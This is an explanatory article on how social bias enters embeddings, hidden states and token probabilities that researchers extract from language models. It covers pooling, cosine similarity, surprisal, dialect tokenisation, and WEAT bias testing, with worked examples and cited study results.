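# Social Bias in Embeddings and Token Probabilities Taken from Language Models for Research

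## What researchers take from a language model and what bias means there

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a sentence and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, and most people know them as chatbots. Sociologists and psychologists can also run interviews, essays or newspaper articles through a pretrained model, meaning one that somebody else has already trained, and use the numbers it produces as data. A number used this way in another analysis is called a derived feature.

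Derived features are easy to obtain and often useful. They also pick up patterns in the training text that are unrelated to the researcher's question, including stereotypes about women or ethnic minorities, and they can be less accurate for people whose way of speaking was rare in that text. How much this matters depends on which numbers the researcher takes, where in the model they come from, and what they are supposed to measure.

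### From text to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. Before the first layer, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most tokens are whole words in English, but they tend to be smaller in other languages. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show a German title of 12 words that breaks into 27 tokens.

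The model then looks up a stored vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from other tokens, an operation called attention. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. After a few layers, the hidden state of "bank" in a sentence about rivers differs from the one in a sentence about loans. Older methods such as word2vec lack this step and give each word the same vector in every sentence, called a static embedding. In a decoder, the design behind GPT, Claude and Llama, a token's hidden state includes information from the tokens before it but not from those after it. In an encoder such as BERT, it includes information from tokens on both sides.

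At the top of a decoder, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of raw scores, the logits. The softmax function turns each logit u into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to all three logits would not change these probabilities, so a single logit means little by itself.

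Researchers can take static vectors from the bottom of the model, hidden states from any layer, and logits or probabilities from the top. Probabilities can also be used to classify text. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, describe prompting a model for the sentiment of a sentence and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. A chatbot goes one step further and generates its answer by drawing one token at a time from these same probabilities.

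### One vector for a whole sentence

A transformer produces one vector, called a hidden state, per token, but most studies need one vector per sentence or document. Pooling reduces these vectors to one. The simplest methods average the token vectors (mean pooling) or use the hidden state of one special token, such as the one that begins every BERT input.

Neither the opening marker's vector nor the mean of the token vectors works well as a sentence embedding unless the model has been tuned for that purpose. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) measured how well the similarity of embeddings correlated with human similarity ratings for seven sets of sentence pairs, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. In untuned BERT, the opening marker's vector scored 29 on average and the mean of the token vectors scored 55. Averaged GloVe vectors, a static embedding older than BERT, scored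 61. Reimers and Gurevych then tuned BERT on about a million sentence pairs labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it, and the average rose to 75.

Current embedding models apply similar tuning to large decoders. The usual procedure, described in *PromptEmbedder* (2026), is to put a task instruction before the text, take the hidden state of an end marker, and tune the model with a contrastive loss, which pulls matching texts together and pushes others apart. The last position is the natural choice in a decoder because it is the only one whose hidden state reflects the whole text. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out that, without tuning, this hidden state serves to predict the next token rather than to summarise the text. One workaround is to prompt the model for the sentence's meaning in one word, so that predicting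 the next token is roughly the same as summarising the sentence. Another is to use an intermediate layer, since the same paper cites results on 32 embedding tasks in which these layers often beat the final one.

No pooling rule is best in every setting. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) reports its best results with mean pooling, which beat even pooling with trainable weights. *ReverseEOL* (2026) gets its best results from the last token, using untuned decoders and the one-word prompt. Two researchers who run the same interviews through the same model can therefore get different data if they pool differently, and the results of a bias test on one pooling rule may not hold for the other.

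### Cosine similarity and surprisal

The commonest way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. The cosine ranges from −1 to 1. The textbook chapter *Embeddings*, also by Jurafsky and Martin, gives an example using raw counts of how often a word occurs near "pie", "data" and "computer". The vectors are (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information". The cosine is 0.996 between "information" and "digital" and 0.018 between "information" and "cherry".

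People read cosine similarity between vectors as closeness of meaning. This is riskiest in language models that have not been tuned for similarity, because their vectors often bunch in a narrow part of the space and even unrelated sentences score high. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models. In the ten models with well-spread vectors, most of them tuned for similarity, no measure beat cosine by a usable margin. In the other nine, the best alternative raised the correlation with the correct labels by 0.055 on average, and a measure that compares only the rank order of the vectors' entries achieved almost all of that gain. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, derive cases where cosine values are arbitrary by-products of training settings.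 Their derivation covers only linear models, but they argue that the warning also applies to deep networks. At the least, cosine values from different models are not directly comparable.

Surprisal is the corresponding number for probabilities:

surprisal(word) = −log p(word | context)

In Jurafsky and Martin's example of next-word prediction, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08 after the words "So long and thanks for". Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so a word that is certain to come next has a surprisal of zero. Using base 2, the surprisal of "all" is 1.18 bits and that of "that" is 3.64 bits.

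If the tokeniser splits a word, researchers can add the surprisals of its parts, because the parts' probabilities multiply. But many tokenisers attach the space to the start of the following word, so the end of a word is clear only from the next token. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) shows that simply multiplying the parts' probabilities then gives the wrong result, and supplies a correction that needs no extra run of the model. *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (2025) handles the problem with an explicit end-of-word term.

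Social scientists measure concepts such as ideology or novelty with embeddings or, increasingly, with prompts. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) examines prompt-based measurement in eight flagship journals. Psychologists who study reading use surprisal to predict how long people spend on a word, and *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (2024) relates surprisal from five German-language models to differences between individuals. Psychiatry researchers compute the similarity between successive stretches of a patient's speech and treat low similarity as a possible sign of disorganised thought. Economists embed job advertisements, patents and central-bank statements to measure how similar jobs, inventions or policy positions are.

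### Association bias and differential error

A derived feature shows association bias when it links a social group with a trait, role or valence in a stereotyped way. Jurafsky and Martin mention the sentence "The professor said that he". A model trained on many sentences like this may come to associate professors with male pronouns, and the surprisal of "she" in that position will then be too high.

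*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2024) defines social bias as the divergence of the observed associations between a concept and a set of groups from a stated reference. Suppose a model's associations for "scientist" are 70% male and 30% female. The absolute differences sum to 0.4 if the reference is an even split, but to zero if it is a workforce that is itself 70% male. The vectors are the same in both cases, so the researcher has to choose the reference and defend it.

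A feature has differential error when it misses the true value by a different amount, or in a different direction, for different groups. This can happen without any stereotype. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives an example from outside language modelling. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do it more often and by more, so self-reports exaggerate the height gap between them. Similarly, a language model trained on much Standard American English (SAE) and little African American English (AAE) might score interview transcripts 0.2 points too high for SAE speakers and 0.8 too high for AAE speakers. Two groups with identical true scores would then appear to differ by 0.6. If the error were 0.8 for everyone, it would cancel out of the comparison.

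The two faults need different tests. Researchers can look for associations in the model itself with word lists, as in the Word Embedding Association Test, or with counterfactual pairs, which are texts that differ only in a group marker such as a name, a pronoun or a dialect. A pair in two dialects may also hint at differential error, provided the meaning stays the same. To measure that error in real data, though, researchers need gold-standard labels (careful human measurements treated as the truth) for enough people in each group. Even these labels can mislead. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a toxicity classifier might agree well with human raters simply because both mistake AAE for toxicity.

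Associations and differential error also need different remedies. Removing gender information from an embedding may weaken an association, but it does not help a model that handles a dialect badly. Statistical correction with human labels can repair a study's estimates without changing the model's associations. The two faults overlap in practice, because an association produces differential error whenever it raises or lowers one group's scores.

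### When the bias is the object of study

Sometimes the association is exactly what the researcher wants. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, treated static word embeddings as a record of how past writers described women and ethnic minorities. They used a separate embedding for each decade of the twentieth century, trained on text from that decade, and a further one trained on Google News for the present. To score an occupation for gender, they averaged the vectors of words such as "she" and "female", did the same for male words, and computed how much closer the occupation lay to one average than to the other. (They used Euclidean distance, not cosine.)

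Garg and colleagues then compared the scores with women's actual share of each occupation. In the Google News vectors, the gender score explained about half the variation in that share (r² = 0.499). The relation also held in every decade from 1910 to 1990, though more weakly, with r² never below 0.123. The scores also reflected stereotypes that workforce shares did not explain. When they removed the part explained by workforce shares from both the embedding scores and people's ratings of how "male" or "female" each job seemed, the remainders had a correlation of 0.81.

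Other results were much weaker. The r² against census shares was 0.279 for Hispanic workers and 0.065 for Asian workers, and the latter leaves nearly all the variation unexplained. The method could not cover Black Americans because it identified ethnic groups by surname, and the common surnames of Black and White Americans overlap too much. The method has good support as a measure of gender in occupations, but the evidence for using it to measure ethnicity is patchy.

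A researcher might use the same vectors to score how much expertise a job demands, by taking the cosine between each job description and a few words for expertise. If "nurse" lies near feminine words, and feminine words lie far from "expert", nursing jobs score lower for reasons unrelated to what nurses know. The association that Garg and colleagues measured is an error in this study, because the researcher is using the embedding to measure expertise instead.

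Li and colleagues put the problem in algebra. Split each embedding into a part c for the concept of interest and a part z for everything else, such as topic, style or dialect. Even if the split were perfectly clean, the cosine of the full vectors would mix the two:

cos = (c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂) / (√(|c₁|² + |z₁|²) √(|c₂|² + |z₂|²))

Two documents can have a cosine of 0.9, which a researcher would read as nearly identical, even when their concept parts share nothing. This happens if the concept parts have length 1 and are at right angles, and the remaining parts are identical with length 3.

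### What to write down before any test

The social sciences have a standard discipline for this situation, measurement modeling, which Jacobs and Wallach recommend to computer scientists. It starts by separating the construct, a thing of interest that nobody can observe directly, from its operationalization, the procedure that yields a number. A measurement model states the assumed link between the two. An error model states how the number may miss, in the simplest case as

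measured value = true value + ε

where ε averages zero. Differential error can hide in that last assumption, since ε may average zero over the whole sample and not within each group.

The researcher then has to test these assumptions. Reliability means that similar inputs give similar outputs. Validity is always a matter of degree and, in Jacobs and Wallach's account, has seven aspects: whether the numbers look plausible, cover the whole construct, match other measures of it, avoid capturing unrelated constructs, predict related outcomes, support reasonable hypotheses, and have acceptable consequences when people use them.

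Published papers tend to define the concept they measure but do less to validate the measure. Li and colleagues coded 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose computational measures of social concepts. Ten defined their construct fully and seven in part. Only one established agreement with an independent measure, and none fully ruled out that its score reflected something else. Li and colleagues therefore ask researchers to provide a definition, a list of nuisance dimensions, and a set of example texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline before any modelling.

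A study of social groups needs a little more than that. Take one that scores the coherence of patients' speech by the cosine between successive sentences. Its authors should put on paper:

- what they mean by coherence, and what should not affect the score (dialect, topic, length of answer);
- the exact recipe, including model version, layer, pooling, similarity measure and any prompt;
- which groups they will compare, and how they know who belongs to which;
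- whether a link between group and score would be a finding or a contaminant, and against what reference they would call it biased;
- whether they assume equal error across groups, and what independent measure, such as clinicians' ratings, could prove them wrong.

The list of things that should not affect the score deserves the most care. Li and colleagues used sentence embeddings to score short online comments for gratitude. Variants of the score separated grateful comments from the rest with an AUC (the chance that a grateful comment scores higher than another comment) between 0.94 and 0.97. Topic features made from word counts accounted for 78% of the variation in the score. Some of that overlap is presumably harmless, since word counts include "thanks", which is a normal way to express gratitude. How much is harmless depends on what the researcher had already decided should not affect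 the score.

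## How bias gets from training text into vectors and probabilities

A language model learns both from what people write about a group and from what the group's members write, so dialect and gender can affect a score even though they usually should not. Text about a group is the usual source of association bias. Differential error is more likely when the training text contains little of the group's own writing, because the model then has few examples of the group's language.

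### What the training text contains

Few developers publish their training text, so most of the evidence comes from open models. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied Dolma, the collection of about three trillion tokens used to train the open model OLMo 7B. For each of 220 occupations, they took 100,000 documents and counted how often gendered words such as "he" and "her" appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and "homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85%. Bias scores that use an even split as the reference rated construction jobs as the most biased. They rated healthcare support as almost unbiased, even though the field mostly employs women, because women were scarcer in this text than in the American workforce.

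In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for AAE in 12 open collections of training text. Their automatic classifier labelled between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as AAE. Three native speakers then checked a sample from C4, a widely used collection, and found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts the classifier had picked. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

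The AAE that gets into training text is often unlike everyday speech. Of the C4 texts with real AAE features, the annotators thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written, and some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. About 12% of the C4 documents that the classifier labelled as AAE shared runs of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. The annotators also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed no better than chance on which ones, so that figure is unreliable. Filtering makes the shortage worse. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters that developers use to select pages by language, toxicity or quality, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than SAE.

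### How tokenisers split dialects

Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. It starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common spellings become single tokens, and rarer ones are split into several. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) gives the example of "doing", which may be one token while "doin" is split into "do" and "in". Which words stay whole also depends on the sample. The paper's tokeniser built from Twitter kept "lmao" whole and split "precursor", while the one built from biomedical abstracts kept "precursor" whole and split "lmao", as well as splitting "queer" into three tokens.

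A model has to learn to put such pieces back together, which could make it less accurate on the rarer spelling. Wegmann and colleagues trained small BERT models with different tokenisers and tested them on four language tasks. With the best tokeniser, the average score was 81.7 on the original texts, 79.7 on versions converted into other dialects and 68.4 on versions with typing errors. Using different text to build the tokeniser changed the dialect score by less than a point.

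The differences in token counts between English dialects are also small. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) compared seven tokenisers, from GPT-2's to GPT-5's, on AAE tweets and human rewrites of them in SAE. The AAE versions needed 0.07 more tokens per word on average. Yang also tested SAE texts that a rule-based program had converted into five dialects. AAE, Appalachian and Chicano English needed more tokens than SAE, but Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer, and the dialects ranked in nearly the same order for every tokeniser. Yang notes that this order loosely follows the incomes of the dialects' speakers, though with only five dialects this could easily be chance.

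Differences between languages are much larger. Across 16 African languages and ten models, *The Token Tax* (2025) links each additional token per word to a drop in accuracy of up to 18.5 percentage points, though the link was statistically significant in only about half of the regressions.

For a study of English dialects, the more practical risk is in how the researcher averages surprisal. Averaging per token divides the AAE total by a slightly larger number than averaging per word does, so the two methods give different gaps between the dialects.

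### From co-occurrence to directions and probabilities

During training, a model repeatedly guesses a missing token, which is the next token for a decoder and a masked token for BERT. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to lower the surprisal of the actual tokens. Words that appear in similar contexts require similar guesses, so they end up with similar vectors. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows how clusters of related words emerge solely from which words follow which contexts.

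The mathematics is clearest for static embeddings such as word2vec. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on a result that these models learn vectors from a table of word co-occurrences. With enough dimensions, the dot product of two vectors is roughly

wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ log( Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ) )

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j appear close together, and Pᵢ Pⱼ is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains that vectors with fewer dimensions keep only the strongest patterns in the table, and each added dimension adds a finer one.

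This formula is enough to show why a stereotype can lie along a direction. Suppose "nurse" appears near "she" four times as often as chance would predict, and near "he" half as often. Then

w(nurse) · (w(she) − w(he)) ≈ log 4 − log 0.5 = log 8 ≈ 2.1

The difference w(she) − w(he) is a vector, so it defines a direction. A word's position along that direction measures how much more the word co-occurs with "she" than with "he". A word that co-occurs equally with both would score zero.

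Deleting the sentences that directly link a group to a stereotype may not remove much of the bias. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared together, and the months' vectors still formed a circle in calendar order. Many other words vary with the season, and their co-occurrences with each month were enough to restore the pattern. The paper covers months, years and places, but not social groups. If gender behaves the same way, a corpus with no sentence containing both "she" and "nurse" could still produce a vector for "nurse" that leans feminine, because "nurse" would co-occur with gendered names and words for clothing and family.

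The proof does not extend to transformers, although Karkada and colleagues found the same shapes in the hidden states of large language models. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) also gives direct evidence for gender. It computes a gender direction in four open models by taking the differences within nine word pairs, such as "she" and "he", and keeping the main axis along which those differences vary. The positions of first names along this axis roughly matched the share of Americans with each name who are women.

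An and colleagues then added an occupation to the prompt. When the occupation was mainly female, such as nurse, the name's vector moved towards the female end, and the model gave "female" a higher probability as the answer to a question about the person's gender. Mainly male occupations had the opposite effect. In most of the models, ambiguous names moved furthest. The same association therefore appears in both the vectors and the token probabilities that researchers extract.

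### Why directions for different traits overlap

A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles. A model could in principle keep "kind" entirely separate from "beautiful". Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether models do this, using the stored token vectors at the bottom of Gemma 3 models. They built directions for 28 scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, each from ten pairs of opposites:

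direction = average of (a⁺ − a⁻) / |a⁺ − a⁻|

where a⁺ and a⁻ are the vectors of the two words in a pair. They scored 301 words by their cosine with each direction and compared the scores with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

Many pairs of directions were close to a right angle, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Scales with similar human ratings tended to have similar directions, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two patterns. Three underlying dimensions accounted for 40 to 55% of the variation in the 28 scores, compared with about 11% if the scales had been independent. The first dimension ran from bad to good, as it does in human ratings.

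Kozlowski and colleagues also tested whether the overlap affects the model's output. They shifted a word's vector along one direction and had the model rate the word on a different scale. Shifting "winter" toward "beautiful", for instance, also made the model more likely to rate it as kind. These side effects grew with the cosine between the two directions, reaching about ten percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model.

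If two directions have a cosine of 0.2, moving a vector one unit along the first moves it 0.2 units along the second. An expertise direction that leans towards the masculine end of the gender direction would therefore lower the expertise scores of nursing jobs.

A transformation that removed the correlations between the dimensions made the scores agree about 20% less well with human ratings. Some of the overlap is evidently part of what the words mean to people, which is one reason erasing a direction can damage other information. These results are for vectors that have not yet passed through any layer, and the overlaps may well change in the layers above.

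### What tuning and pooling add

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by training it further on example answers, on preferences between answers, and on tasks with checkable solutions. This training can leave stereotypes in place. In Thaler and colleagues' study, the base OLMo model slightly exaggerated the shortage of women in its training text. The tuned versions wrote about women more often, but the stereotyped pattern across occupations remained.

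Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed the newer OLMo 3 through each stage of training. They asked it for short stories about people in 15 occupations without specifying the person's gender. The odds of a female character were 2.3 times the base model's after the first stage of tuning, 2.8 times after the second and 3.1 times after the third. The differences between occupations stayed large. Relative to stories about an artist, the odds of a female character were 8.2 times as high for a secretary and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter.

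Word counts in the tuning data do not explain the shift. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male words in the first-stage data, and most mentions of the 15 occupations leaned male. Even before tuning, OLMo 3 wrote about women more often than their share of most occupations would suggest, the opposite of what Thaler and colleagues found in the older OLMo. Both results can be true because the prompts and training data differed, but a researcher cannot guess which way a model leans from a study of its predecessor.

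Pooling can strengthen a signal that is faint in any single token. Averaging 100 token vectors shrinks whatever varies independently between them to about a tenth of its size, but keeps whatever they share. If a dialect shifts most tokens slightly in the same direction, the shift will be clearer in the average. Using only the last token's hidden state avoids averaging, but that state can also carry the dialect. Contrastive tuning might weaken the signal if the matching texts it pulls together include different dialects.

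### The same content in two dialects

*The Dialect Tax* traces AAE from training text to vectors and probabilities. Besides the tweets and the rule-converted texts, Yang used about 1,200 reasoning problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each in an SAE and an AAE version. The two versions pose the same problem, so any difference in the numbers should come from the wording.

Yang first checked that an embedding model treats such pairs as similar. In EmbeddingGemma, AAE tweets and their SAE rewrites had an average cosine of 0.92, which most people would read as "nearly the same meaning". Unrelated texts averaged 0.41, and the rule-converted texts scored above 0.98. The AAE–SAE average was higher than the cosine for translations into any of six languages, but slightly lower than that for SAE tweets with 5% of their characters replaced at random (0.956).

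The probabilities differed more. Yang measured entropy, the average surprisal a model's own probabilities imply for the next token, as a measure of the model's uncertainty. In nine tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, entropy over the problem text was higher for the AAE version in 93% of pairs. Surprisal for the actual tokens was also higher for AAE, by about 0.56 nats (0.8 bits) per token in the nine corresponding base models. A reading researcher who used these values without correction would conclude that AAE texts are harder to predict for everyone, including people who speak AAE.

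To test whether tokenisation was the cause, Yang gave the nine tuned models the same problems one character at a time, so that "doin" and "doing" were split in the same way. Entropy was still higher for AAE in 93% of pairs. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. The way words are split at the moment of use is therefore unlikely to cause most of the gap. Tokenisers may still contribute, because all nine models had learned from ordinary tokens, and a model trained on characters from the start might behave differently.

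Yang then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify a problem's dialect from the model's hidden state at the point where it answers. The probe was right at least 99% of the time in all nine models. With character-level input, it was still right between 86% and nearly 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Yang also ran two experiments on training itself, using gradients, the changes to a model's weights that would make a given text more probable. Yang expected the two versions of a problem to produce similar gradients, since they contain the same knowledge. Their average cosine similarity was only 0.35, compared with 0.57 for unrelated SAE problems. Randomly dropping 15% of the characters in an SAE text had about the same effect as switching to AAE. Yang concludes that dialect affects what a model learns from a text more than content does. The comparison probably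 exaggerates this somewhat, because the unrelated problems came from the same benchmark and share its format and stock phrases. The low cosine also shows only that the weight changes differ. The higher surprisal is better evidence that AAE is harder to learn.

In the other experiment, Yang gave ten reward models the same problem and answer in both dialects. Reward models score answers during tuning and so steer what a chatbot learns. Eight of the ten scored one dialect higher by a statistically significant margin, but it was not always the same dialect. On average, scores were higher for SAE in programming problems and for AAE in logic and planning, and all the effects were small. Single tokens that occur only in the AAE texts scored higher than those that occur only in the SAE texts. Tuning with these reward models would be unlikely to close the gap, and it could push different models in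 different directions.

### When decodable information matters

Two texts can score as nearly identical in meaning while their vectors still give away the dialect, and with it a clue to the speaker's group. Yang's figures do not show this for one and the same set of vectors. The 0.92 comes from an embedding model applied to tweets, and the 99% from the hidden states of other models on reasoning problems. But simple geometry shows that the two are compatible. Suppose both versions of a text share a content part of length 1, and differ only in a dialect part at right angles to it, which is +d for SAE and −d for AAE. Their cosine is

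cos = (1 − d²) / (1 + d²)

When d is 0.204, the cosine is 0.92. The dialect part is only a fifth as long as the content part, but a probe that uses only the dialect part would classify every text correctly.

Whether this matters depends on how the researcher uses the embeddings. Suppose the researcher scores each text by its cosine with a reference text. If the reference has no dialect part, both versions get the same score, however well a probe performs. If the reference is in SAE and its vector has length 1 and a dialect part of 0.3, the SAE version scores 0.12 higher than the AAE version with the same content. In a regression that uses the whole embedding, the effect depends on how much weight the fitted model puts on the dialect part.

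A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to harm. A classifier that only counted words would probably do well too, because the texts differ in wording. High similarity between hidden states doesn't rule out harm either. The final hidden states for AAE problems were closer to those for the SAE originals than the ones for translations or misspelled versions were. Yet AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, and none of the others lowered it by more than 1.2. Matched guise probing is one way to look for the consequences of encoding dialect, by comparing the traits a model predicts for speakers of two dialects.

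Yang trained no models, so *The Dialect Tax* cannot show at which stage the gaps arise, although its title and conclusions describe a bias that builds up throughout. Its texts are tweets, rule-based conversions and exam-style problems, and nobody knows yet how well the figures apply to interviews or clinical transcripts. Yang also did not test any derived feature in an actual study, where a difference of 0.12 might obscure the effect of interest or be too small to distinguish from noise.

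An and colleagues tested whether decodable gender information is related to bias in a model's answers. They gave models biographies with the names and pronouns removed, inserted different first names, and asked for the person's occupation. Llama identified dietitians correctly more often when they had feminine names, and pastors when they had masculine names. For each of 28 occupations, An and colleagues compared this bias with how strongly the name's position on the gender axis tracked the probability of the right answer. The two measures correlated at 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral, so the axis partly predicts where bias will appear. But it failed to predict the bias for nurses and journalists, and it predicted a bias for physicians and accountants that did not appear in the answers.

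## Testing embeddings and similarity scores for bias

After extracting embeddings or similarity scores, a researcher can check them for bias in several ways. Word lists can be used to test whether the model associates a group with a trait. The researcher can also swap names or pronouns in the study's own texts to measure how much a score changes when only the group marker changes, or train a probe to test whether the vectors can be used to predict a speaker's group. The word-list test is the oldest, so researchers have had the most time to find its flaws.

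### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists measure unconscious associations with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words as fast as they can. Most people are quicker to label flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than the other way round. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which adapts the IAT to static embeddings by using cosine similarity in place of sorting speed.

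WEAT needs four lists of words. The target sets, X and Y, are equal in size and represent the groups to compare, such as European American and African American names. The attribute sets, A and B, represent opposite traits, such as pleasant and unpleasant. Each target word w gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

A name with a positive score lies closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. The effect size d is the gap between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words together:

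d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y)

A permutation test measures how likely chance is to produce a gap as large as the real one. The researcher pools the target words, splits them in half in every possible way, and recomputes the gap for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with a gap at least as large as the real one.

In GloVe vectors trained on web text, flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names, with an effect size of 1.41 and a p-value below 10⁻⁸. The IAT studies that supplied the words had found effect sizes of 1.35 and 1.17 in people. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn that these similar numbers mean different things in the two tests. The IAT's p-value reflects variation between people, while WEAT's reflects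 only variation between words. A tiny p-value in WEAT means that the result does not depend on a few of the names, but the result might still not hold in another model.

An example with four words shows how far effect size and p-value can diverge. Suppose the two words in X have scores of 0.10 and 0.06, and the two in Y have scores of −0.02 and −0.06. The group means are 0.08 and −0.04, so the gap is 0.12. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is 0.073, which gives

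d = 0.12 / 0.073 ≈ 1.64

This effect size is large, given that the maximum with two words per set is about 1.73 (the maximum approaches 2 as the sets grow), but it is not statistically significant. There are only six ways to split four words into an X pair and a Y pair. The real split has the largest gap of the six, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17, which is the smallest one-sided p-value that any set of scores could give. As *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) points out, a large effect size does not guarantee significance. The smallest possible p-value is 0.05 with three words per set, 0.014 with four, and 0.004 with five.

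Some software's output obscures this limit. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain that the original WEAT code fits a normal curve to the permuted gaps and calculates the p-value from the curve's tail. For the four words above, this would give about 0.05 rather than 0.17. May and colleagues instead count the splits directly, or draw a large random sample of them when there are more than 100,000.

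The effect size also does not depend on the scale of the scores. If all four scores were a hundred times smaller, d would still be 1.64, although a cosine gap of 0.0012 would hardly affect any study. The raw gap is therefore worth reporting next to d. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

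### Rare names and unpleasant words

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had to drop some African American names because they were too rare in the training text. Names that are just common enough to keep can still skew the results. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other, so a rare name can end up near unpleasant words even if nobody has written anything unpleasant about people with that name.

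Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, showed how badly this can mislead a study. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas and trained a word2vec model on a mixture of tweets from all the areas. For each area, they then trained a copy of the model further on 500,000 local tweets and ran WEAT on it, with Black and White names as the groups. The areas' WEAT scores correlated significantly with all five measures of racial animus, including average IAT results (0.23) and residential segregation (−0.19), but three of the five correlations had the wrong sign. For instance, areas with more racial resentment in surveys had lower anti-Black WEAT scores.

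All five links remained significant when van Loon and colleagues controlled for poverty, education, population and region. When they controlled instead for how often Black names appeared relative to White ones, none remained significant, and the coefficient for IAT results fell from 0.23 to 0.06. Name frequency explained less of the link with segregation, whose coefficient fell only from −0.19 to −0.12. Still, Black names were rarer in tweets from areas with few Black residents, and WEAT had largely measured that rarity.

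The study covers only word2vec. Rare names carry an additional risk in a transformer because the tokeniser is more likely to split them into pieces. For either kind of model, the researcher can match the two sets of names on frequency. A simple check is to run WEAT on common White names against rare ones. If the rare names score as less pleasant, frequency is affecting the results.

### Race dimensions with unequal ends

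Many studies place words on an axis that runs from one group to the other, and treat zero as neutral. This works only if the two ends are equally close to words that have nothing to do with either group. *Whose Centre Holds?* (Ohamadike et al., 2026) tested this for race, using African and European names in three static embeddings: Google News, South African news and the general-purpose Wiki-News. Neutral, positive and negative words all lay closer to the European names. The skew was strongest in Wiki-News.

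Ohamadike and colleagues interpret the skew as a sign that whiteness is the unmarked norm in these embeddings. The rarity of African names could also contribute. Either way, the skew moves the neutral point away from zero. Suppose "table" has a cosine of 0.30 with the average European name and 0.20 with the average African one. It scores 0.10 towards the European end, although the word has nothing to do with race. A researcher who treated zero as neutral would report that an occupation with the same score is associated with whiteness.

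WEAT partly avoids this problem, because a shift that affects every target word equally cancels out when the researcher subtracts one group's mean from the other's. The shift remains in scores for single words or documents, so it helps to score a set of neutral words first and to report the similarity to each end as well as the difference between them.

The two ends of an axis can also differ in how much their names vary. Ohamadike and colleagues argue that the more varied end tends to have more influence on the axis. In their results, the African end was more varied in Google News and Wiki-News, and the European end was more varied in South African news. *Anchoring race*, which uses embeddings from the same three sources, found that sub-Saharan African and European names gave more stable dimensions than other categories and matched human ratings best. American names generalised less well,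 which is a problem for the many tests that rely on them.

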